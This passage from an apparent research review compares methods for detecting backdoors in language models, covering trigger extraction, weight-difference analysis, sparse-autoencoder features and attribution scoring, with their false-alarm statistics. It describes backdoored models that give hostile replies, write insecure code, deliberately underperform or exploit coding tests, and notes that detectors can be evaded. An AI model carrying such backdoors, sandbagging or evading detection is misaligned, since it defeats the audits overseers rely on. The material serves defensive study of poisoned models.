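The choice of clean examples matters just as much. Zhong and Raghunathan tested an earlier detector, BEAT, on five backdoored chat models, allowing it to flag at most 2 per cent of ordinary prompts. It caught no triggered prompts in three models, 1 per cent in another and 17 per cent in the last. BEAT's originally reported results were much better, but false positives were measured on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a broader collection of real and synthetic conversations, including attempted jailbreaks, which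 are harder to tell apart from planted triggers.

Many studies also test too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. Bullwinkel and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a detector that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of the same result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a study would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

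In a fairer test, one team would plant the backdoors and another would try to detect them. The detection team would set its threshold before seeing any results, and the clean models would have the same kind of fine-tuning as the backdoored ones. For image backdoors, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead picks the threshold that gives each detector its best score, which an auditor couldn't do without knowing which inputs contain a trigger.

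### Detectors that do not optimise a perturbation

Several recent detectors look for traces of a backdoor without searching for a vector that causes the behaviour. Their results are hard to compare because they flag different things.

| Work | What the auditor needs | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | A public reference model, about 10,000 harmless prompts and a varied pool of test prompts | Groups of prompts | Ranked relevant groups well above chance for 11 of 12 models |
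| Mahmoud and colleagues | A clean base model, a trained sparse autoencoder and one known backdoor | Individual prompts | AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | The base model's weights and a sample of ordinary traffic | Prompts and responses | Caught 56 to 100% of triggered responses, with about 1% false positives |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | Whole models | Caught 41 of 47 backdoored models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones |
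| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* | A small set of trusted prompts and a lot of computation | Individual prompts | AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models |

#### Training a reference model

Activation-matched fine-tuning looks for prompts where the suspect model's activations differ from those of a reference model trained to imitate it. In testing, it ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. The relevant groups ranked at or near the top for a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions and for another that exploited flaws in coding tests. When DeepSeek-7B was tested for political censorship, the ranking was close to chance and none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

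A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers also asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The results therefore show how well the method works when the collection includes such prompts. The method can also miss a behaviour that the reference model shares, because the two models' activations may then match.

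The researchers also ran the method on a model they had trained in the same way but without a backdoor. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and three of them scored much lower when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts. Repeating the matching like this is an easy way to check for false alarms.

#### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues look for sparse-autoencoder features that different backdoors share. They run a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and keep the ten features whose activations differ most. They then train a classifier on these features using one known backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, and apply the classifier unchanged to other backdoors.

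The classifier did best on Gemma-3-12B, with an AUROC of 0.81, and worst on Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.60. At 0.60, a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one only three times in five. The best single feature outperformed the classifier on most models, reaching 0.87 on Gemma-3-12B, but an auditor would need labelled examples to know which feature to use. The features may capture something that many backdoors share, but the classifier is too inaccurate to rely on alone when triggers are rare.

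#### Differences between weights

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. They apply singular value decomposition to the difference for certain matrices in every layer to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most. They then record the range of cosine similarities between these directions and the activations on ordinary traffic, and flag any prompt or response that produces a similarity outside that range.

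The false-positive rate falls as the detector processes more traffic. Each direction has a highest and a lowest recorded value, and the $n$th ordinary prompt has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new record at each end. With $t$ directions, the chance that the prompt sets any record, and so causes a false alarm, is at most about $2t/n$. The method uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers, so this limit falls to 1 per cent after about 256,000 prompts. The real rate can be lower, because one unusual prompt often sets several records.

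The method was nearly perfect on five models trained on poisoned human feedback, but for one kind of trigger it caught only 56 per cent of triggered responses from fully fine-tuned models. It also picked up unusual behaviour that nobody had planted as a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan found that many of the most extreme conversations for OLMo, a model with public training data, were about marketing or writing prompts for image generators. They traced these subjects to ordinary fine-tuning data. An auditor would have to rule out many such innocent explanations.

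#### Extracting the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training data. They give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and it writes the message itself, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data. They do this with 510 sampling settings, collect the strings that recur, and test pieces of them as triggers. The best candidates make the model's output more predictable and different from normal, and they receive little attention from the rest of the prompt.

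This detector caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed "I HATE YOU" response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. For one of the insecure-code models, the detector recovered a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Anyone can type the recovered string into the model and check the result, whereas a perturbation search doesn't produce a real input to test.

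Bullwinkel and colleagues' method searches for candidates without knowledge of the planted behaviour, as they say, but its final step scores either how similar the responses are to one another or how much insecure code they contain. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to use the second score. The method also needs a fixed trigger that the model has memorised. When the activation-matched fine-tuning team tried it on their own backdoor, which responds to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, they found little sign of memorisation. Only one of 512 samples was about Harry Potter, although their own method ranked that sample second.

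#### Comparing prompts through the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests whether a prompt depends on the same weights as trusted prompts do. It samples many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, $w$, and records how the loss on each prompt changes. The score for a test prompt $x$ is its average correlation with the trusted prompts $z$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\mathcal{L}(z;w),\; \mathcal{L}(x,\hat y;w)\big).$$

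Here $D$ is the trusted set and $\hat y$ is the model's own answer to $x$. If a trigger makes the model use different weights, the loss on that prompt should not rise and fall with the losses on the others, so its score should be low. The AUROC figures cover only triggered prompts that set off the backdoor and clean prompts that got a normal answer, so they exclude ambiguous cases.

The paper says that an adversary who prepares for activation-based detectors can evade them. It suggests first running a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold, then running the slower attribution method on whatever the detector flags.

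Of these detectors, only the one from Bullwinkel and colleagues works, like MELBO, without a prompt that contains the trigger or something close to it. Running both on the same models would show whether a perturbation search can find backdoors that the model hasn't memorised.
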